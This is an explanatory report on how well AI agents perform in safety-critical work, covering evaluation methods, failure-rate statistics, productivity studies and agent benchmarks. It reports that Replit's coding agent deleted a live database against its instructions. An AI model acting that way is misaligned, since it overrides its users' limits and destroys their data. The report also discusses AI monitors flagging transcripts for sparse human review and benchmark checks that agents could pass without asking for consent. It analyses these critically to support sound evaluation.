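# AI agents in safety-critical work: the evidence on effectiveness, flexibility and scalability

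## AI agents, safety-critical work and what counts as evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions through software tools or machinery. A system that looks up trains, buys a ticket and rebooks if the train is cancelled is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question about train times barely counts as one. Most recent agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, but driverless cars and industrial controllers also fit the definition, and engineers were building those well before language models became useful. Companies now offer agents for work in which a mistake can injure or kill, and claim that they do this work well, adapt to new situations and can be extended cheaply to more of it.

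The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Brookings Institution workshop of more than 40 experts, where some accounts defined agency by tool use and others required that the system keep learning. It recommends treating agency as a matter of degree and asking what a given system can do and how it can fail. An earlier OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), also treats agency as a matter of degree. It grades a system by how hard its goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected and how far it gets without supervision. A system can score high on one of these and low on another. For example, a driverless car may run for hours without supervision but perform only one kind of task.

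### One task, step by step

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to move a patient's MRI scan to an earlier date. The agent first observes by reading the request, the patient's record and the scanner's calendar. Then it plans. An MRI scanner's strong magnet can disturb some pacemakers, so a good plan checks the record for implants before finding a slot, booking it and writing to the patient. The agent acts by sending a command to the booking system, then checks the response. If the system returns an error because a clerk has just taken the slot, the agent records this in its memory, returns to the calendar and tries the next slot. It repeats this until the booking succeeds or it reaches a limit on attempts.

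Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, find that this same loop underlies most agent designs. They warn that errors can build up as it repeats and that some actions cannot be undone. For example, if the agent misses the pacemaker, which appears only in a scanned letter from another hospital, every later step can still go perfectly. The final check will also pass, because the agent checks that the booking exists, not that the scan is safe.

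A language model only produces text, so it cannot do any of this alone. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold passes the record to the model, recognises when the model's text contains a command, sends that command to the booking system and returns the reply to the model. It also limits which systems the agent can reach and determines when it must stop. Often one company trains the model and another builds the scaffold. Any test result applies to the model and scaffold together, so a hospital that switches to a newer model, or gives the old one an extra tool, has a system that nobody has tested yet.

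### Safety-critical work and levels of autonomy

Work is safety-critical when a failure in it can cause death, injury or serious damage. Moving an appointment is mostly clerical work, but the search for implants is safety-critical. Al-Refai and colleagues note that engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can call a system safe, even if it performs well on average.

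How much the system may do without a person also matters. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent only advises. For example, it suggests a slot and a clerk books it. At the next level it acts after a person approves, and at the highest it acts alone. Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan for a user who wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. A rule that the assistant must ask before buying would have prevented this. Driving has a finer scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock distinguish cars that may ask a human to take over, cars that need no human under certain conditions, and cars that can drive wherever a person could. A system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work.

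What a test has to cover depends on the agent's level of autonomy. When the agent only advises, the patient's outcome depends on whether the clinician takes the advice, so a test of the software alone is incomplete. When a person must approve each action, the outcome depends heavily on how often that person catches mistakes. Tabassi and colleagues point out that agents can act faster than people can review. Someone who approves hundreds of actions a day may not be checking them properly.

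### Turning the claims into tests

The claim that an agent "works well" becomes testable once we specify a comparator and an outcome. For a decision about adoption, the comparator should be current practice, which here means the clerks who book scans today, using their existing checklists. The outcome should be what people care about, such as patients scanned sooner and nobody harmed. Effectiveness is how much better that outcome is with the agent than under current practice.

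Outcomes of that kind are often slow or rare, so researchers measure a proxy, something easier to count that stands in for them, such as bookings completed without an error message. A proxy is useful if it moves with the real outcome, which has to be checked. Tabassi and colleagues recommend checking, as psychology and medicine do, whether a measure captures the intended concept, covers all of it and predicts performance in real use. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, an agent tuned to avoid error messages might learn to book only patients whose appointments are easy to book.

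Flexibility is how well an agent's performance holds up when the task, wording, tools or surroundings change. Testers can measure it by repeating a test after, for example, rewording the request, taking the booking system offline for a minute or moving the agent to a hospital with different forms. Some changes will push the agent outside its operating domain, where it should notice and hand over to a person. An agent that keeps booking anyway has failed, even if the bookings happen to be fine.

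Scalability is easier to confuse with sales than effectiveness or flexibility is. Shavit and colleagues give the example of radiology, where an agent that compiled reports and asked patients follow-up questions could let one radiologist see many more patients. Testing scalability means adding agents, cases or sites and checking whether quality holds, while also measuring the cost and the supervision required. If a clerk needs two minutes to review each booking, a thousand bookings a day take 33 hours to review, which is more than four people's working day, so the need for review limits how far the agent can scale. Developers can also often raise accuracy by letting a model compute for longer, which increases running costs, so an accuracy score reported without its cost can be misleading.

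### From demonstration to operating record

The weakest evidence is a demonstration, which consists of one run or a handful, usually chosen by the agent's maker. It proves that the agent can do the task at least once. It doesn't give a failure rate, because outsiders don't know how many earlier runs failed.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which gives a success rate and lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. But the tasks may have leaked into a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory, and developers may tune their systems to the test. The success rate also doesn't show what kind of failures occurred, since a badly formatted date and a deleted database can each count as one failed task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a coding assistant from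 Replit deleted a live database, against its instructions, after it was judged capable in internal assessments.

Simulation tests the agent in an artificial copy of the workplace, where a crash does no real harm and testers can stage rare dangers as often as they like. The results carry over only as far as the copy resembles the original, and people are hard to copy. For example, simulated patients mumble or forget their medication only if the designers programmed them to.

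In a supervised pilot, the agent handles real cases while a person watches and can step in. Pilots reveal problems that simulations left out, such as missing records and awkward working habits. But they are usually small, and the supervision affects the results. If a clerk corrects one booking in fifty, the patients' results reflect the work of both the agent and the clerk. Many pilots also lack a comparison group, so nobody learns how many errors the clerks would have made alone.

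A randomised trial fixes that last problem by letting chance decide which patients or clinics get the agent. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than luck would explain is very likely due to the agent. This is the best evidence there is for effectiveness. It is poor at finding rare harm, because a trial with a few thousand patients can detect a change in a common outcome and still miss a fatal error that occurs once in fifty thousand cases. It also tests only one version of the software, in the places that agreed to take part.

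Only a long operating record covers enough exposure for analysts to count rare disasters. The difficulty is that they must construct the comparison afterwards. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025) lists the ways this can go wrong for driverless cars. Any software update or change in the surroundings may make earlier miles a poor guide to current safety. Human crash rates vary widely with conditions, and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline. A good average may also hide concentrations of risk.

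So the order of the evidence depends on the question. A good trial is better than a long record for establishing cause, but no feasible trial is large enough to measure the rate of deaths that happen once in a hundred million miles.

### What a clean record proves

Safety claims often take the form "no serious incidents so far". How much that is worth depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong, and the calculation is short. Let p be the true probability of failure in each case, and suppose an agent handles n independent cases without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier the run. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of one in twenty, so the largest failure rate still compatible with the clean run is the p that solves

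(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 cases without a failure, this is 0.99%, compared with 1% under the rule. For ten cases, it is 26%, compared with 30%, which is why Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reserve the rule for samples above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to report keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

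Drug safety provides an example. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was expected to be able to follow 1,250 patients. By the rule of three, if none of them had a liver problem, the true rate would be below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 liver problems were expected among that many patients, so a comparison group was added. The rule of three applies only when there are no failures. When failures occur, some of which would have happened anyway, the rate has to be judged against a comparison group.

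The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and the failure rate is constant. A thousand near-identical bookings amount to fewer than a thousand independent tests. The cases must also resemble the ones the agent will meet later, and someone must have checked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero harm how thorough the search for harm was, how many people the study covered and for how long. If nobody follows up the patients with pacemakers, any harm to them will be missing from the agent's record.

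The rule also gives the size of test needed to show that a failure rate is below a target p. The test needs about 3/p cases without a failure, so stricter targets need larger tests. Carter and Woolson give the example of an add-on treatment meant to protect patients from a cancer drug that damages hearing in up to 31% of them. Seven treated patients with undamaged hearing would be enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the new rate was below 31%. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

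### The standard in aviation

Aviation sets the strictest targets that most people have heard of. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance on equipment failures in large aircraft from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States. Under this guidance, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Severity | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
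|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

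An agent that succeeds on 90% of a benchmark's tasks and does one task an hour would fail 0.1 times an hour. That is 100 million times the limit for catastrophic failures, but most failed tasks hurt nobody. The agent would meet the limit only if no more than one in 100 million of its failures were catastrophic, and the 90% score doesn't measure what share of them are.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to a safety standard that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of one per ten million flight hours for all such faults together. They later assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred distinct ways, and divided the ceiling equally among them. The resulting limit of one per billion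 flight hours applies to each kind of failure separately, a detail that Rabanser and colleagues omit when they shorten it to one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The FAA adds that the number is not a goal for accident rates, and that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. As a rule, no single fault may lead to catastrophe, however improbable the fault is.

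Nobody shows compliance just by accumulating flight hours, because the rule of three would require three billion of them without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made a similar estimate at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a first failure is more than a million years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same limit using a different argument. If an observer with no prior knowledge has seen a program run for some number of hours without failing, they can give only even odds that it will run for as long again.

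Engineers get around this for hardware by adding backups and multiplying their small failure probabilities together. This is valid if the backups fail independently, but that assumption is doubtful for software. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that run every second and vote on the answer, each failing once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Separately written programs do tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Agents that run on the same model and check one another's work are presumably more alike than separately written programs.

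A one-in-a-billion failure rate is not the right target for every job, because how reliable an agent must be depends on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini observed that surgery by humans already fails fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients.

### The choice of cases

*Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from a task force at the French research institute Inria, draws on a consultation with 30 companies across the G7 countries. It finds that agents are catching on first where people can verify the output and recover from a failure. Safety-critical work often meets neither condition, so much of the evidence on language-model agents comes from benchmarks, laboratory experiments and simulated patients, along with a state pilot in Utah. The randomised trial among the cases, run in clinics in Kenya, tested a tool that only advises. The long operating record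 comes from driverless cars, and some of the experience with machines that control physical plant comes from industrial systems older than today's language models. The cases include all of these because the strongest evidence is not always about the newest systems. A result from one kind of system applies to another only where the task, the level of autonomy and the ways of failing are similar.

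## Claimed gains and the studies behind them

Most of the case for AI agents is that they save time. A lot of paid work consists of moving information between systems, waiting for replies and chasing people who haven't sent any, and an agent can do this at any hour and for many cases at once. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked practitioners why they had built the agents they now run. Of those who answered, 80% wanted to raise productivity and 72% wanted to cut the hours people spend on a task. Some teams reported that an agent that takes minutes to respond is still ten times faster than people doing the same work, which matters most where staff are short. One such agent prepares requests for insurance approval so that clinicians don't have to.

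The argument may well extend to safety-critical work, since a clinician with less paperwork has more time for patients and software doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift. But only 12% of the respondents named reducing risk as a reason for building an agent, and Pan and colleagues point out that a fall in risk takes much longer to confirm than a saving in time. The published gains are therefore mostly in speed and volume.

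### Where the numbers come from

Siemens (2025) announced AI agents for factories on 12 May under the line "Productivity aimed to increase by up to 50% for industrial companies". On another page, Siemens writes that it envisions increases of that size for its customers. Both statements describe a target rather than a measured result. "Up to" also sets only a ceiling, so a 2% gain would be consistent with the claim.

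Another claim also began as a target, but the company gave outside researchers the records to check it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a packaged change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and reports that the company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

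It is harder to say how much of that came from AI, because everyone was also under pressure to hit the target. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they took up AI tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was precise enough to rule out zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hospitals and power stations tend to run a lot of old software, so the lower figure may be more relevant to them.

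The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over the work that humans no longer did. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, which is reassuring, but He et al. treat that as a coarse measure of quality. A rare, dangerous bug could easily fail to show up in it.

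*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports Microsoft's study of its own engineers who took up either of two coding agents in the first full week of January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%) than a statistical model estimated they would have without the agents. The researchers built the model from the output of engineers who used neither agent. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect, as they should have.

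Microsoft's engineers already had AI help in their code editors, so the 24% gain is what agents added on top of that. The adopters had also volunteered early and were probably keener than their colleagues. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of one of the two agents, and they disclose this in the paper. The Microsoft-owned agent showed a 25% gain in the weeks when people used it, compared with 11% for the other.

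These two studies are decent evidence that AI tools increase how much code enthusiastic software companies produce. Earlier results were more mixed. In one experiment that Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite, AI made 16 developers take 19% longer on their own work. Neither study tried to measure harm, and both research teams warn that a merged pull request is a proxy that gives little indication of the change's value.

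National statistics don't settle the matter either. American output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, and optimists credit AI with some of the difference. An economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested this in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. If AI were responsible, the industries most exposed to it should have sped up most, but none of six measures of exposure predicted which industries did. However, the industry data stop at 2024, before most companies had agents, and they cover AI of every kind. The result is therefore a reason not to cite the national figures as proof that agents work, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

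### What researchers choose to measure

In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, a Stanford-led group (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) looked for the evidence behind such claims. They searched two databases for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied a way of evaluating agents. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers and agreed on 85% of them, and a third settled the rest. This left 84 academic papers and industry reports.

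The reviewers then answered yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it reported task performance, involved human users or tracked business impact. One "yes" was enough for a paper to count in a category.

| Type of measure | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Task success, accuracy, speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | Failure rates, robustness, compliance | 53% |
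| Human-centred | Trust, ease of use, fit with existing work | 30% |
| Economic | Cost savings, return on investment | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred | | 15% |

Only 5% of the papers followed an agent over time. The 15% that combined technical and human-centred measures is below the roughly 25% expected if the use of each were independent of the other (83% of 30%). So the researchers who test whether agents can do a task seem to be largely separate from those who test whether people can work with them.

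These figures call for some caution because they are not quite consistent. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also report that 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers used technical measures. The overall share should lie between those two, but the reported 83% is below both. The human-centred figures have the same problem, with 34% and 57% in the two groups but 30% overall. A chart in the appendix covers all 138 screened papers, so some percentages may use a different total from others. A correction might change the exact numbers but probably not the broad pattern.

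The coding is also limited because it records only whether a paper contains a type of measure. A paper that examined one failure in passing counts the same as one built around failures, and a paper could count as human-centred even if an AI model simulated the user. The researchers acknowledge that companies keep many of their evaluations private, so published papers may be a poor guide to what companies know.

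The title says that the imbalance "undermines" productivity claims, and it does leave many of them unsupported, but gains that nobody has measured may still be real. To show that agents disappoint in practice, the paper relies on case studies, some of which are weak. For example, it states that diagnostic agents with 95% accuracy on benchmarks ended up in limited advisory roles, but the source it cites is a 2021 magazine article about AI tools for detecting covid, published before anybody was selling agents based on large language models.

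*Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026), a later review of health care alone, supports the general complaint. It started with 1,070 records and kept 43 studies, most of them from 2025. Most of the studies tested agents in simulations or laboratories, and few reported patient outcomes or harms. In one randomised trial, an agent drafted thorough reports on nerve and muscle tests, but physicians found it awkward and made little use of it.

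### How much companies let agents do

The agents that researchers test may differ from those that companies run. Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, and their findings suggest that companies supervised agents closely. In 68% of cases, an agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% of teams relied on people to evaluate the agent's work.

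Both percentages come from far fewer than 306 people. Only 86 respondents described a system that was in production or in a pilot, and every question was optional. The 68% comes from 60 systems and the 74% from 31. Even a random sample of 31 systems would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events. According to the paper's summary, 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick several methods, and 52% ticked evaluation by another AI model. So the 74% is the share of teams that use human evaluation, whether or not it is their main method. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

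The same study has a more useful result for judging claims of effectiveness: only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks. These gaps sometimes have a practical cause. For example, one human resources agent replaced a mix of staff procedures and old software that nobody could easily test as a unit.

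Later surveys found similar caution in ordinary companies. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated 12 companies from 0 to 5 on agent autonomy, based on their most advanced use of agents in production. Seven were at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did bounded jobs such as analysing logs, and people or automatic tests checked the results before anyone used them. One company under safety regulation required two evaluators for each code review. In a 2026 survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), humans verified 69% of agents' decisions, and about half of the projects in large enterprises had not got past a pilot.

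*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes OECD interviews with 25 organisations in 11 countries. None gave an agent unrestricted autonomy. Many let agents work alone up to a checkpoint, where a person had to approve the next stage. They used agents mainly where the task was structured, somebody could check the result, and mistakes were limited or reversible. The Inria paper *Agentic AI* reports nearly the same conditions from a consultation of 30 companies. Its examples include customer-service agents that pass difficult cases to staff, and software agents that write tests and propose repairs. About 83% of the companies also declared a "very strong" intention to explore or invest in agents, but this figure doesn't measure how well agents perform.

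The companies that build the most advanced models have gone further in reducing human review. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between one and ten of every 100,000 internal coding runs for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. These are software companies supervising their own tools, so a hospital would be unwise to copy these review rates. But their practices show that it is no longer safe to assume that a person checks an agent's work.

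### From billing to patients

*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) found that in health care, too, early deployments were mostly administrative, such as booking appointments, answering questions about bills and handling insurers' approvals. It catalogued 29 clinical agents, including research prototypes, from a search up to October 2025, and graded the evidence for each on a four-step scale. Twenty have the bottom grade, which means that no peer-reviewed evaluation exists. The other nine have the next grade up, for early tests by simulation or observation. None had reached the grade for a prospective study with a comparator in real clinical work, and none had been tested in a randomised trial like the one in Kenyan clinics of a tool that only advises.

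Many of the reported savings are the sellers' own figures. For example, Cohere Health reports that its agent automatically approves 90% of the treatment requests it handles, a figure that Xu and colleagues want independently audited. They also mention a JPMorgan system for reading contracts, which reportedly saves 360,000 hours of lawyers' time a year. One of their two sources for that number is a Bloomberg story from February 2017, so it is much older than the kind of agent whose benefits it appears to support.

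Even if the administrative savings are real, they may not carry over to treatment. Suppose a hypothetical agent processes a bill in one minute instead of ten but gets one bill in fifty wrong, and each mistake takes an hour to correct. Corrections add an average of 1.2 minutes per bill, so the hospital still saves nearly eight minutes on each. If an equally fast and error-prone agent wrote prescriptions, some of its mistakes would injure patients, which no amount of staff time could undo. A pharmacist could check every prescription, but if a proper check took nine minutes, it would cancel the time saved. A one-minute check would keep most of the saving but might miss more mistakes.

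Checking is also harder in some kinds of work than in others. A programmer can run a test suite and learn within minutes whether an agent's code works. Pan and colleagues found that teams with AI agents for insurance work learned of errors much later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Xu and colleagues argue that a scheduling agent succeeds if the appointment is right, regardless of how the agent chose it, but that in diagnosis the quality of the reasoning is part of the quality of care. They add that an agent can turn a small error into a large one. If a transcription tool gets a drug's name wrong, the result is a faulty note, but an agent might order the wrong drug before a clinician reads the note.

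The reported gains also come from the most favourable cases, because companies chose first tasks where mistakes did little harm and were easy to spot. Conditions in safety-critical work can change abruptly. Xu and colleagues cite a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within three weeks of the first covid case, its alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The model was not an agent and only raised alerts, which staff could ignore. An agent permitted to order treatment might have acted on them.

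Administrative work can still do harm. An insurer's agent that wrongly refuses a request can delay a patient's treatment, and Xu and colleagues warn that insurers may use agents to find more reasons to refuse. The risk depends on whether anyone can catch and undo a mistake in time, which can differ between two steps of the same task.

### What the Replit deletion proves

The Replit case that Rabanser and colleagues describe dates from July 2025, when the company's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin later recovered the data.

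One incident like this is enough to show that it can happen. The agent was able to delete the database because it still had the access to do so, and the written instruction not to touch the database couldn't block the action. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed instead limit what their agents are able to do. One agent that investigates faults can read the live system but not alter it, and others must work in an isolated copy until their changes pass a set of checks.

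We can't tell from the incident how often agents delete databases, because we don't know how many times they could have done so. One deletion in ten thousand sessions would be alarming for a company that runs thousands of sessions a day, while one in ten million might compare well with the rate for human programmers. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues collect other famous failures, which nobody has published alongside the number of orders or conversations that went fine. An AI system at a McDonald's drive-through added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order, and a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares.

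The number of reported incidents isn't a very good measure of how often agents fail, because it also depends on how many agents are running and how many failures become public. If reports double in a year while use grows tenfold, the rate of reported failures has fallen by 80%. But if companies have also started disclosing fewer of their failures, the true rate may have risen. Where companies aren't required to report incidents, we mostly hear about them when customers complain in public, which customers are more likely to do if the story is funny or shocking.

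Estimating a failure rate requires looking for failures as well as counting runs. The figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* imply that Anthropic's agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, since the 100,000 that monitors flag are one or two in every thousand. People read only about 50 of those transcripts, so a count of failures would depend almost entirely on what the AI monitors detect. To estimate the rate of failures the monitors miss, someone would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

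## Benchmarks for multi-step tasks

Failures are easier to count on a benchmark than in an agent's everyday work, because the benchmark's designers define a correct result in advance. The best-known general benchmarks cover office and software work. None involves patients or heavy machinery, but developers quote the scores when they release a model, so buyers in every field see them.

| Benchmark | Task | What counts as success | Score and date |
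|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported bug in a real program | The program passes its tests | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench | Do technical jobs by typing commands, such as configuring a network | Test scripts accept the result | 77.3% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) |
| OSWorld | Use ordinary desktop software | A script finds the right files and settings at the end | 66.3% (late 2025) |
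| WebArena | Complete errands on working copies of websites | The answer or the site's final state is right | 61.7% (early 2025) |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require browsing and reading files | The short answer matches the key | 80%, together with τ-bench (mid-2026) |
| τ-bench | Serve a simulated customer under a written policy | The final database matches the correct one | 80%, together with GAIA (mid-2026) |
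| Remote Labor Index | Complete a paid freelance project | Human graders rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The scores come from different dates and test setups, so the table doesn't rank these jobs by difficulty. SWE-bench takes its bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The original set has 2,294 bugs (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 2026), and SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set that people have checked. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) lists the 95.0% score. It also reports that one model got three different scores on a harder version of the test, because the scaffold alone moves results by 10 to 20 points.

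Agents' scores on OSWorld rose from about 12% to within 6 percentage points of human performance, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On WebArena, they rose from about 14% to 61.7% in some eighteen months, compared with about 78% for people (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, *Beyond the Leaderboard*, 2026). Across GAIA and τ-bench, the most accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* solved 80% of the tasks.

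### A customer-service task, step by step

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* to test whether an agent could talk to a customer and follow a company's rules at the same time. In one of the shop tasks, a second language model plays a customer, Yusuf Rossi, using instructions the agent never sees. Yusuf wants to exchange two items from a delivered order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. He would prefer a full-size keyboard with a coloured backlight, but will accept one without a backlight.

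The agent starts with a written policy, a set of tools and access to the shop's database of customers, orders and products. Under the policy, it must identify the customer, describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. It may exchange items from an order only once.

The agent asks for Yusuf's name and postcode, finds the order and looks up both products. The backlit keyboard is unavailable, so the agent has to offer the plain one. If it has already exchanged the thermostat, it has used up the one exchange allowed and can't exchange the keyboard. An agent that handles each request as it comes up will fail this task, even though it can do each exchange correctly.

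When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a copy in which the designers have made the correct changes. The order must contain the right two replacements, with any price difference charged to the right payment method. This check is easy to run, and it allows the agent to reach the result through any sequence of steps.

However, a check of the final state doesn't show how the agent got there. An agent that never asked Yusuf for his "yes" would pass if it happened to make the right exchange. An agent that does nothing would pass any task where the right response is to refuse and change nothing. The hospital agent that overlooked a pacemaker would also pass, unless the designers had noticed the pacemaker and made "no MRI booking" the correct final state.

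In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. This measure is an early example of the repeated-run measures that the Princeton group later developed.

Later versions of τ-bench simulate customers who are harder to serve. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the repair. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and has 173 tools across ten domains, up from 28 across two in the original. Its correct solutions take an average of 6.5 tool calls, up from 3.0. These changes make the tests better at measuring flexibility, although an angry customer played by a language model may still be easier to handle than a real one.

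### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to buyers than most benchmarks because it compares AI with professionals who were paid for the same jobs. The technology site The Decoder reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. That is an average of $600 per project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* presents the benchmark as a response to research benchmarks that test isolated skills and give little idea of how much work AI can take over.

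When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects (six out of 240). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

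Some of the improvement came from better scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety says it strengthened for the July tests. With 240 projects, the latest figure also has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Even so, the claim that agents fail 97% of freelance projects, which was right in late 2025, would be badly wrong today. A safety assessment that relies on benchmark scores needs to give their dates, and may need to be redone before the purchase goes through.

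### Tasks measured in human hours

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they depend on how difficult the designers made the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean to limit the effect of a few very slow attempts. For some tasks without reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

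The agent then attempts each task six times. Success becomes rarer as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. If t is the time a person needs, the probability of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply success falls around that point. Rearranging the equation gives the task length for any success rate p, a formula that METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions:

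t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

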